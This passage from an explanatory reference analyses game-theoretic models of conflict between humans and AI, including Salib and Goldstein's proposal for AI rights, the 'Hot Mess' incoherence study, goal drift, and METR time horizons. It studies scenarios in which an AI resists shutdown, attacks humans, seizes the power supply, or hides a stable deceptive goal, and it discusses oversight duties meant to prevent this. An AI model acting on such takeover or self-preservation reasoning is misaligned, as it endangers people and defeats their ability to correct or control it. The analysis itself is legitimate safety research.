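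Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters, not the exact numbers. The order would change if war destroyed so much that the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent were 2,500 instead of 5,000. Ignoring would then be the best reply to ignoring, and the game would be a stag hunt before anyone had granted any rights. (The altered payoffs and the tests of the model in this section are this reference's own calculations, unless the text credits someone else.) Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma because it applies widely and is the hardest to escape.

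### Why a right not to be deleted falls short

An obvious remedy is to give AIs a right not to be switched off or reprogrammed. In Salib and Goldstein's version, the AI's owner can still make it work mostly for human goals but has to treat it somewhat better. If the AI obeys, it gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so humans exploiting the AI and the AI obeying is an equilibrium. But if humans left the AI alone, the AI would do better to attack them.

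The arrangement also works only if there is more than 4,000 to divide, because it must leave the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Salib and Goldstein show that if a one-sided attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma but no division satisfies both sides.

They also doubt that an AI would believe the promise. The right takes from humans whatever it gives to the AI, so humans would be tempted to repeal it later. If humans expect the AI to grow stronger, they have a further reason to attack while they still can.

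### Small contracts in place of one big promise

A contract not to attack would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein instead rely on ordinary deals, such as one in which humans provide computing power and the AI designs a vaccine. Without enforcement, each deal is a small prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both keep their word, but if one side takes what the other provides and gives nothing in return, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If a court can make the cheater pay compensation and legal costs, cheating yields only 2, so both sides do better by keeping their word.

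A gain of 3 seems trivial next to the 5,000 from a successful attack, but the two sides can trade again and again, while an attack ends the game. The combined game therefore looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | 3 each per round |

After 1,667 rounds, each side has earned 5,001 from trade, more than it could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the players have escaped the prisoner's dilemma and now face a stag hunt, in which peaceful trade and mutual attack are both equilibria. They support this with research on human conflict, including a finding that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today.

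Their calculation gives distant payoffs the same weight as present ones. They say in a note that discounting would generally only require more rounds, but this is true only for very patient players. With a discount factor of δ, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. At 0.999 it is worth 3,000, and no number of extra rounds can raise it to 5,000.

Whether 0.9994 is demanding depends on how long a round lasts. In an interview (Filan 2025, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*), Salib describes the two sides choosing every day between war and small contracts. If a round is a day, the players must value next year at least about 80 percent as much as this year, which many people would. If a round is a year, they need a horizon of more than 1,600 years. The argument therefore depends on gains from trade accumulating quickly relative to what an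 attacker could seize. Economic growth would help, as long as those gains grow as fast as the amount that could be seized.

Filan, who hosts the podcast, asks whether reputation could serve the same purpose as contracts, since people keep most everyday promises without going to court. Salib agrees that reputation matters but thinks it builds on law. If an AI held digital coins today, its developer could take them, and the law would treat them as the developer's property. Reputation works best in small communities whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and Salib doubts it could support a complex economy of strangers.

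### The model in three rounds

An appendix to the article works through a shorter game with smaller numbers. In each of three rounds, the players can honour a contract, break it, or end the game by attacking. If both honour their contracts, each earns 4. Attacking a player who doesn't attack brings a total of 10 and leaves the victim with 0, and if both attack, each gets 2. Leaving out broken contracts, the choice in the first round comes down to this:

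| | Humans attack | Humans cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| AI cooperates | 0, 10 | 12, 12 |

Three rounds of cooperation are worth 12, so a player who looks three rounds ahead will cooperate if they expect the other player to. A player who looks only two rounds ahead misses the third round's reward, compares 8 from cooperating with 10 from attacking, and attacks. Short-sightedness had the opposite effect in the centipede game, where short-sighted players kept going for longer because they did not foresee a loss.

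Both sides must be far-sighted to avoid an attack. An AI that can see all three rounds but thinks that humans see only two should expect them to attack, and its best reply is to attack as well, which earns it 2 instead of 0. A bad start can also lead to mutual attack. If both sides break their first contract, they earn 1 each and can each finish with at most 9. Because that is less than 10, the appendix gives them the payoffs of mutual attack.

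Players in the appendix's model cooperate even though they know which round is last, because of how the model counts an attacker's winnings. A player who attacks in round three ends up with 10 in total, even if it has already earned 8 from trade. Another round of trade would have brought it to 12. This way of counting makes sense if the earnings are wealth that a war would destroy, but it makes less sense for an AI that wants to discover prime numbers, an example Salib and Goldstein use elsewhere, because a war would not undo its discoveries.

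Suppose instead that an attacker keeps what it has earned and adds its winnings, while a victim still ends up with nothing. Working backward from the last round gives these totals for a player whose partner is willing to trade in the current round:

| Round | Already earned | Total from attacking now | Total from trading now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 18 | 12 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 6 |

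In round three, attacking is also the best reply to an attack, so both sides attack and finish with 8 + 2 = 10. A player that trades in round two can therefore expect at most 10, while attacking in that round would bring 14. So both attack in round two and finish with 6, which makes attacking better in round one as well. They never trade, and each ends up with 2.

This argument requires a known last round. If trade can continue forever, it is worth 4/(1 − δ) from any point on, and attacking is worth 10, so cooperation can be an equilibrium whenever δ is at least 0.6. Salib and Goldstein say in another note that cooperation emerges only in an indefinite game. That is right if attackers keep their earnings, though their own three-round example doesn't need an indefinite game. Salib is less careful in the interview, where he says that players "backwards induct from an indefinite game". Players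 can't use backward induction in a game with no last round, so they can only compare the value of attacking with the value of continuing to trade.

### How sure each side has to be

Salib and Goldstein call cooperation the unique risk-dominant equilibrium of the three-round game. By the usual test, it isn't. Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability q and otherwise attack. Cooperating is worth 12q, and attacking is worth

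10q + 2(1 − q) = 8q + 2.

Cooperating is better only if q is above exactly one half. At even odds both choices are worth 6, so neither equilibrium is risk-dominant.

Even a small change in the payoff from cooperation breaks the tie. If cooperation brings a total of T instead of 12, the threshold becomes 2/(T − 8). A fourth round of trade raises T to 16 and lowers the threshold to 25 percent, and doubling the gains in a three-round game lowers it to 12.5 percent. If T falls to 11, each side has to be at least two-thirds sure that the other will cooperate.

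The same test is more revealing in the main model, where the threshold is 1,000/(T − 4,000):

| Rounds of trade | Total for each side | Confidence needed to trade |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 30,000 | 4% |

At 1,667 rounds, where the article says the dilemma is overcome, a player should trade only if it is almost certain that the other side will too. Cooperation becomes risk-dominant after 2,000 rounds, and after 10,000 a player should trade even if it strongly distrusts the other side.

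These percentages are also harder to reach than they look, because they are the chance that the other side will keep the peace for the whole series. If the other side has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking in each round, the chance that it stays peaceful for 2,000 rounds is about 14 percent.

Salib and Goldstein accept that risk dominance may not be enough for players to coordinate if the payoffs from trade and war are close together, if the players don't know each other's payoffs, or if one doubts that the other is perfectly rational. They think law can help. By granting AIs rights, humans would show that they gain more from trade than from war, that they understand this, and that they intend to act on it.

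The signal would be more convincing if humans sent it before AIs could threaten anyone. Humans could make a weak AI work without pay, so by trading with it instead they would give up free labor, which an insincere player would be less likely to do. In the stag hunt, this corresponds to humans choosing to hunt stag before the AI can make any move.

Another part of the article weakens this argument. Salib and Goldstein say that granting rights early is safe because humans would probably unite to override those rights if AIs did something frightening. A threat to withdraw rights from an AI that attacks needn't undermine trade, since it punishes only the attacker. But the model treats all AIs as one player. If there are many, a peaceful AI has to consider that it could lose its rights because of what another one does.

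New legislation may also make no difference, because if trade is worth so much, humans and AIs might start to respect each other's contracts without it. Salib and Goldstein reply that individual judges, police officers and companies follow the law as it stands. A judge who understood the game theory would still be unlikely to enforce an AI's contract against its owner, and new laws take time to pass.

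### What humans could still sell

All these calculations assume that AIs will keep wanting something that humans have. Trade in existing resources can't last, because each resource eventually reaches whoever values it most. In the long run, the model depends on human labour keeping some value for AIs, even if AIs become better at every job.

Salib and Goldstein think an AI could gain from trading with humans even if it could do their work faster, because of comparative advantage. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour might be able to do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer still gains by hiring him, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that is short of computing power might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could use every chip for its own goal.

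This works only if humans don't use up the resource the AI is short of. People can live without advanced chips but not without energy. An AI short of energy would do better to take over the power supply and, as Salib and Goldstein put it, "let humans starve in the dark".

Comparative advantage can make trading with humans better than leaving them alone, but peace in the model also requires trade to be better than conquest. If human labour added only 0.03 per round instead of 3, trade would need about 167,000 rounds to overtake a successful attack.

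Saklakov's formulas also give an estimate of how much an AI must gain from trade to stay at peace. In the earlier example with a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step, confrontation at no extra cost was worth 99 and compliance about 50. To prevent a confrontation, trade would have to raise the AI's income during peace by 97 percent, or by about 9 percent if the risk of shutdown were 0.1 percent per step. Trade is therefore much more effective at preventing confrontation when the AI is also fairly safe from shutdown. The right to sue for damage would provide some of that safety, though Salib and Goldstein reject protection from deletion as a solution by itself.

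### When the balance of power shifts

War is less attractive if it destroys a lot. In Salib and Goldstein's example, it destroys 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects to end up with 40 percent. Both would prefer an equal split, but this holds only while neither has more than a 62.5 percent chance of winning. An AI with a 90 percent chance expects 72 percent of the total from war, and humans would have to offer it at least that much to avoid one.

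Giving AIs rights could shift power toward them, because an AI that can earn money can buy weapons, influence and better hardware. In Salib and Goldstein's worst case, an AI trades peacefully until humans can no longer threaten or benefit it, and then attacks. Their model predicts that if AIs had no rights, war would start immediately, when humans might still win.

They respond by attaching duties to the rights. AIs could not improve their own abilities without human oversight or invest in weapons, and they would have to report how they use computing power. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI towards becoming uncontrollable, even if the violation had done no harm yet. AIs would have no right to copy themselves freely or to keep their activities private. Humans could also prepare to cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs more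 than people.

The indefinite game also depends on these safeguards. If both sides can foresee when the AI will no longer need humans, trade has a known last round, and the argument for attacking early applies again. If they know only that this will happen eventually, the effect is milder. A 1 percent chance per round that trade will end works like a discount factor of 0.99, which is enough for the appendix's game, which needs 0.6, but not for the main one, which needs 0.9994.

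*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (April 2026) agrees that a single-turn game is too simple for relations between humans and AIs. It also notes that today's AIs have no way to deal with humans who break an agreement. Contract rights would give them one for small breaches. But the paper adds that humans could no longer enforce an equilibrium once AIs surpass them, and Salib and Goldstein's model relies on human courts.

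An AI might still want a legal order for protection against other AIs. *Against Coercion* (2026) gives this as a reason for a superintelligent AI to remain loyal to a "synthetic social contract". This contract would give AIs legal ownership of their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computing resources they need to exist. These rights would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity.

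This goes further than Salib and Goldstein's proposal and partly conflicts with it, since their plan relies on AIs having something to lose. Under the stronger version, a court could still fine an AI but couldn't take away the computing power the AI needs to run. The idea that AIs need protection from each other also requires a model with several AIs, which might compete with each other or join forces against humans. Saklakov discusses both possibilities but leaves the formal analysis to future work.

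## Whether AI systems pursue consistent goals over long tasks

Both models of conflict between humans and AIs assume that the AI has a single goal, which stays the same for hundreds or thousands of steps. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this assumption fits real language models by studying how they fail. An AI that steadily pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same way each time it gets the same task, while one without a steady goal should fail differently each time, which is the "hot mess" of the title.

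### Bias and variance

The method comes from statistics. Suppose three robots each try many times to stop a cart at a mark:

| Robot | Where the cart stops | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 2 metres too far | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0% |
| B | 1 metre too far half the time, otherwise 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| C | 2 metres too far half the time, otherwise 2 metres short | 0 | 4 | 4 | 100% |

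Error is the average squared distance from the mark. Bias is how far the robot's average stopping point is from the mark, and variance is the average squared distance from that stopping point. The parts always add up:

error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by error, using the total of each for a set of tasks. A and C are equally inaccurate, but A makes the same mistake every time, so its incoherence is zero. Because incoherence is the share of error due to variance, not the size of the error, a robot that misses by only a centimetre, half the time on each side, is as incoherent as C.

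For multiple-choice questions, the paper measures distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which the Diplomacy programs used to stay close to human play. Let y put all its weight on the right answer, let f be the model's probabilities in one attempt, and let f̄ be a geometric average of f over all attempts. Then

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)],

where the first term is the bias part and the second is the variance.

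The main experiments, run in summer 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 models. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objectives. In most experiments, each model tried each task at least 30 times.

### Length, difficulty and size

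The clearest result from Hägele and colleagues was that models were more incoherent on tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one example, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time it was asked a question about being disconnected.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain why longer reasoning is more incoherent. To check, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both, but incoherence was much higher in the longer half.

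Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Averaging several answers from o4-mini also reduced incoherence, because variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers while bias stayed the same. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file.

Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors overall. Their errors also became less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose as size increased, though the trend was noisy.

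Arithmetic may explain part of that rise. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in a share p of its attempts and the right answer in the rest. Using squared distances, its error is 2p and its squared bias is 2p², so its incoherence is 1 − p. A model that is always wrong therefore has an incoherence of 0, while a better model that is right half the time has an incoherence of 50 percent, even if their goals are the same.

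Hägele and colleagues also trained small models to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The models learned to predict the optimiser's next step from its current position, with both written as digits. They then had to find the lowest point themselves, starting each step where the previous one ended.

Incoherence rose as the models took more steps, although it levelled off in smaller models once they got stuck. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, and increasing their size reduced bias faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. They suggest that future AI failures may therefore look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of an unintended goal.

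This conclusion doesn't cover goals that developers reward by mistake. A model that gets better at earning the wrong reward will pursue it more consistently, and Hägele and colleagues worry that bias would then dominate.

### Whether scattered answers tell us about goals

RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the "Hot Mess" paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. Under this measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 is almost completely incoherent, though it hardly ever fails, while a broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that the small models in the optimiser experiment missed the lowest point because they lacked ability, so their bias is not evidence of a tendency to pursue the wrong goal.

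Hägele and colleagues replied in the comments on RobertM's post. They agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of their writing overstated the implications for superintelligence. They have since changed their summary to say "error incoherence". But they defended the measure, arguing that if a model with low bias did pursue a wrong goal, the goal would probably differ between copies and change over time. They also argued that a deceptive AI with one hidden goal would show up as bias.

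That is right if the AI acts on its hidden goal nearly every time. If it does so in only one attempt in ten, and always in the same way, the formula above gives an incoherence of 90 percent. A low measured bias therefore doesn't rule out a stable hidden goal.

The two sides also disagree about how model size affects coherence. RobertM says that in most of the experiments, larger models were as coherent as smaller ones or more so. One of the authors replied that intelligence is associated with incoherence in two of the three main comparisons. One of those two is the optimiser experiment, and the other is a survey from Sohl-Dickstein (2023), the essay that proposed the hot mess theory. In the survey, separate groups of people ranked the intelligence and coherence of animals, people, organisations and AI models, and entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Only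 the third, the Qwen3 comparison, measures the errors of ordinary language models, and its result was mixed.

The link between longer attempts and more varied answers has withstood criticism better, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long argument may justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, answers from longer attempts would vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

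Another commenter on RobertM's post raised a problem that matters for games. The best strategy in matching pennies is to toss a coin, so a perfect player would look highly incoherent if researchers scored its moves against a single "correct" move. A poker program that bluffs at the optimal rate would too. The paper avoids this problem because its tasks have fixed targets, but anyone applying the measure to strategic play would first have to separate deliberate randomness from mistakes.

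### Keeping a goal during one task

The hot mess experiments mostly compare separate attempts that each start afresh. A forecaster who models an AI as a player also needs to know whether it keeps its goal during a single long run. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated investment fund. They told models to maximise profit, then sent them news and messages urging them to reduce emissions instead. When a model has invested its whole budget, its drift is the share in stocks that serve the wrong goal.

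GPT-4o mini drifted from its assigned goal of making a profit, while the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept to it for all 30 steps, apart from small fluctuations. But some of the newer models failed to keep to the goal when they took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

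Some models had the opposite problem and kept an old goal for too long. Menon and colleagues let each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote its instructions to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently failed to switch, while Sonnet with extended reasoning usually switched.

According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), drift is hard to catch because it builds up from actions that each seem plausible. A plan doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay on course, and a final check may find the problem only after the agent has wasted a lot of work.

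These results make it hard to represent a model's goals with a fixed table of payoffs, because the history the model reads can change what it pursues. An opponent who can add to that history may be able to change the model's goal as well as its beliefs.

### Whether capable systems become consistent

All of these experiments tested models that companies have since replaced. Omohundro's argument is about how AI systems will change as they become more capable. An agent might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and pay a cent each time it swaps a drink for one it prefers. If it starts with tea, it pays to swap to juice, then to coffee, then back to tea, which leaves it with the same drink and 3 cents less. If it noticed this, it would have a reason to fix its preferences, because otherwise it would keep losing money to anyone willing to trade.

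The AI researcher David Krueger coined the term "convergent rationality thesis" for the broader idea that AI systems become more like rational agents as they become more capable. One argument for it is that if training tasks are complex enough, the simplest system that performs well may be one that makes its own plans to reach a goal. Krueger argues that a system could be dangerous without being very rational, so the case for worrying about AI doesn't depend on the thesis.

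Elliott Thornley disputes the mathematical support for this view in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it were maximising an average payoff. It doesn't show that an agent that violates those conditions will lose anything.

One of the conditions is completeness, which means that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday plus $100 to the same holiday alone, but can't rank either against a new bicycle. It might swap the holiday and the $100 for the bicycle, then swap the bicycle for the holiday alone, and lose $100. Thornley points out that the agent can avoid this loss, without ranking the bicycle against the holidays, by never choosing something worse than an option it has already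 turned down.

An agent that can't weigh some of its goals against each other may gain by becoming more consistent. For example, an agent might want paperclips and staples but have no exchange rate between them, so it refuses any trade that would leave it with less of either. It expects one of two equally likely offers: 5 staples for 1 paperclip, or 5 paperclips for 1 staple. If it refuses both, it gains nothing. If it commits in advance to accepting whichever offer comes, it gains an average of 2 paperclips and 2 staples. An agent that plans ahead therefore has a reason to adopt an exchange rate, though this doesn't show that training will produce an agent that does so.

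We also learn little about what an agent wants from knowing that it is consistent. A robot that does nothing but twitch is perfectly consistent if its only goal is to twitch. To predict that an AI will seek power, we also need to assume it has a goal that power would help it achieve.

### Drexler's objection

The engineer Eric Drexler thinks the rational-agent model is a poor starting point. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each performing a limited task, rather than a single agent with its own goals. In *The Resource Frame* (2026), he attributes the usual view of AI as an agent to our experience with animals and people. He argues that self-preservation underlies everything organisms do because evolution kept those that survived and reproduced. Developers, however, select AI systems for task performance, and the training objective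 doesn't include a system's own survival.

Many AI applications also combine several models that each run briefly, which makes it unclear what would be trying to survive. Drexler accepts that models can learn to imitate human ambition and self-preservation from their training text. But he thinks these patterns depend on context and are easier to change than basic drives. He also accepts that systems acting on long-term goals would have reasons to seek resources and avoid shutdown, but he objects to assuming that every highly capable system acts on such goals.

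Drexler says that those who consider capability itself dangerous have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes a dangerous agent, whereas he only has to show that some designs don't.

Companies won't necessarily choose a safe design just because one exists. People want AI systems to achieve things, and a system that can pursue a goal for weeks without help is more useful than one that needs constant instructions. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* argues that less coherent systems will struggle to compete in the marketplace, and possibly in training.

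A collection of services can also act as a single player. Economists treat a company as one player even though its employees have their own goals, and a group of AI models could behave the same way. Drexler would address this by dividing up the work, so that some models propose plans, people choose between them, and other models carry out limited parts of the chosen plan. If people really do make the choices, the player has those people's goals, and the AI mainly affects how well the player can pursue them.

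### Longer tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how well they can work for long periods. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its main measure, the 50 percent time horizon. They timed skilled people on a range of tasks, then estimated the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour, and it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

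Longer time horizons are good evidence that models can stick to an assigned goal for longer, because a model that lost track of the goal would rarely finish a long task. This is consistent with the hot mess result, which concerns how errors divide into bias and variance, not how many there are. A model could complete far longer tasks than its predecessor, and its remaining failures could still vary from one attempt to the next.

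A 50 percent success rate is also a low standard for a player supposed to carry out its plans without mistakes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the late-2025 model had a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50 percent success but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. If the model's chance of failing were the same in every minute of work, its time horizon at 80 percent would be about 93 minutes. It therefore failed more of the short tasks than a constant failure rate predicts, so losing track over time can't be its only problem.

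Success rates are lower on some kinds of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents completed 46 percent of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. Tasks that require judgement are even harder. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the results useful.

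### Why long tasks don't test foresight about others

A time horizon of several hours means that the task would take a skilled person several hours, not that the AI system plans that far ahead. A system can finish a long programming job by writing some code, running the tests and fixing whatever fails, without planning more than a few steps ahead. The time horizon also doesn't measure how much the system values later rewards, which determines whether the AI in Saklakov's model resists shutdown.

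Software doesn't try to outguess the programmer, so it won't respond to a successful correction by adopting a new strategy. In matching pennies, by contrast, a successful move stops working once the opponent expects it.

The guessing game shows most clearly the difference between completing long tasks and anticipating other players. A person can do the arithmetic in a minute, so by METR's measure it is a very short task. But a model that can complete week-long software projects could still be bad at judging how many steps the other players will reason. A model also gets fewer chances to correct a mistake in a strategic game. A programmer whose code fails a test can usually try again, but when Claude misjudged GPT-5.2 on turn 11 of a simulated nuclear crisis, it lost that turn.
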